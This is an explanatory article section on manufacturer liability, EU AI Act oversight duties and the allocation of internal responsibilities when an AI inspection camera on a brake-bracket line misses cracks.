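In the United States, companies have a legal duty to recall defective products. Under federal vehicle-safety rules, a manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days after determining that a safety defect exists. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. A vehicle maker is responsible for original parts too, so it would have to recall cars fitted with the cracked brackets even if another company made and inspected the brackets. For most other consumer goods, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a potentially serious hazard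 to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reveals it.

These duties do not depend on whether a person or a machine missed the defect, as Tesla's recall shows.

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law, and Germany's version explicitly covers software and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

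Under liability without fault, the injured driver has to prove that the bracket was defective and caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. A record that an inspector approved the bracket would therefore not by itself protect the manufacturer.

The driver has a weaker claim against the camera's supplier, because its software never became part of the car. The manufacturer would probably have to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the price of the camera, the manufacturer bears the remaining costs. The rules may change again, since EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

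### Machinery and human oversight

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, mainly covers the safety of people around a machine. The maker of an inspection station must prevent the reject arm from injuring workers, but the regulation does not set a detection rate for cracks. A plant that substantially modifies a machine can take on the maker's legal duties.

The AI Act deals more directly with people who supervise software. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

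- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the authorities.

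Together the articles cover information, skill and the power to intervene. Neither explicitly requires enough time for each decision or protects the pay of a worker who stops the line, although "support" could include both. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because an inspector who has three seconds per part can know about the bias and still not have time to search the part.

Article 26 requires companies to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered only about a third of the 17 months in Tesla's recall, so a plant should keep its logs longer.

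### When factory software counts as high-risk

Most software that checks product quality will probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the Act sets two conditions for being high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must require an independent conformity assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and clarified the first condition. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, count misses and false alarms as possible failures.

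A camera that looks for scratches on decorative caps is clearly outside the high-risk category. The bracket camera is probably outside it too, though the draft guidelines do not cover a case like it. They describe a safety component as part of a regulated product, and this camera stays in the factory. An ordinary inspection machine also does not usually need an independent assessment. The case for calling the camera high-risk is that a miss could injure a driver, and the guidelines treat detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function.

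Control software is more likely to qualify as a safety component because its failure can directly cause an accident. The draft guidelines give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a release of carbon monoxide.

The Act also lists high-risk uses that do not depend on product safety law. One is managing workers. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, this includes tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour. An otherwise low-risk inspection AI could therefore come under the Act if it also rates a plant's inspectors. Another high-risk use is as a safety component in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test there is whether the AI directly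 protects the infrastructure from physical harm.

| System | Likely status | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Camera checking caps for scratches | Not high-risk | – |
| Camera checking brake brackets for cracks | Probably not high-risk | – |
| Vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near | High-risk if the machine requires independent assessment | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
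| AI that shuts down pressure equipment before it bursts | High-risk if the equipment requires independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that rates inspectors' performance | Usually high-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The July amendment postponed the rules to these dates partly because technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A model on sale before the date that applies to it remains exempt unless its design changes significantly.

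Under the amendment, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so machine makers will have to make human oversight possible. The amendment does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over, so the plant's duty to give overseers training, authority and support may have to come from other workplace law.

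### Duties on the bracket line

The law leaves most of the internal division of responsibility to the company, so the plant has to write its own. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a useful model. Under that code, developers of general-purpose AI must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A bracket factory can use the same idea, although the code does not apply to it, and keep the person who manages a risk separate from the person who checks the results.

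| Duty | Who | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit for cracks | Design engineer | Tests showing which cracks make a bracket fail |
| Approve the camera's threshold | Quality manager | Miss and false reject rates on recent parts, for each type of defect |
| Set the pace and staffing | Production manager, with the quality manager's consent | Detection rates measured at that pace |
| Override the camera | Inspector | Enough time, reference samples and no penalty for stopping the line |
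| Review overrides | Quality engineer who does not report to production | The parts themselves and a test of their true condition |
| Act when monitoring fails | Shift supervisor | Power to stop the line and hold parts immediately |
| Release held parts | Quality manager or a named deputy | Results of a new inspection |
| Decide whether to report or recall | A company director | Direct access to the quality manager and the data |
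| Report software faults and changes | System supplier | A contract that requires it |

The inspector should be free to reject a bracket that the camera passed, because a wrong rejection does little harm. Passing a bracket that the camera flagged is riskier, so a second person should check it before it leaves. If the camera falsely rejects 1% of good brackets, the second person would have about 72 brackets to check per shift, which would take 36 minutes at 30 seconds each.

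Monitoring can fail because a test gives a bad result or because nobody runs it. In either case, the supervisor should hold every bracket made since the last good test, without first having to prove that the camera is faulty. Only the quality manager or the deputy should be able to release the brackets.

Suppose the investigation into the injured driver's bracket finds that the camera began to miss this type of crack after a software update. The supplier answers to the manufacturer if it did not disclose the change. The quality manager answers if they knew about the update and let production continue without retesting the camera. If the line kept running after a reference part failed, the supervisor has to explain why. The inspector, who had three seconds to check the part while the screen showed "good", should not be blamed for the miss. Under the EU's rules, the manufacturer would still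 be liable to the driver, whichever of them made the mistake.
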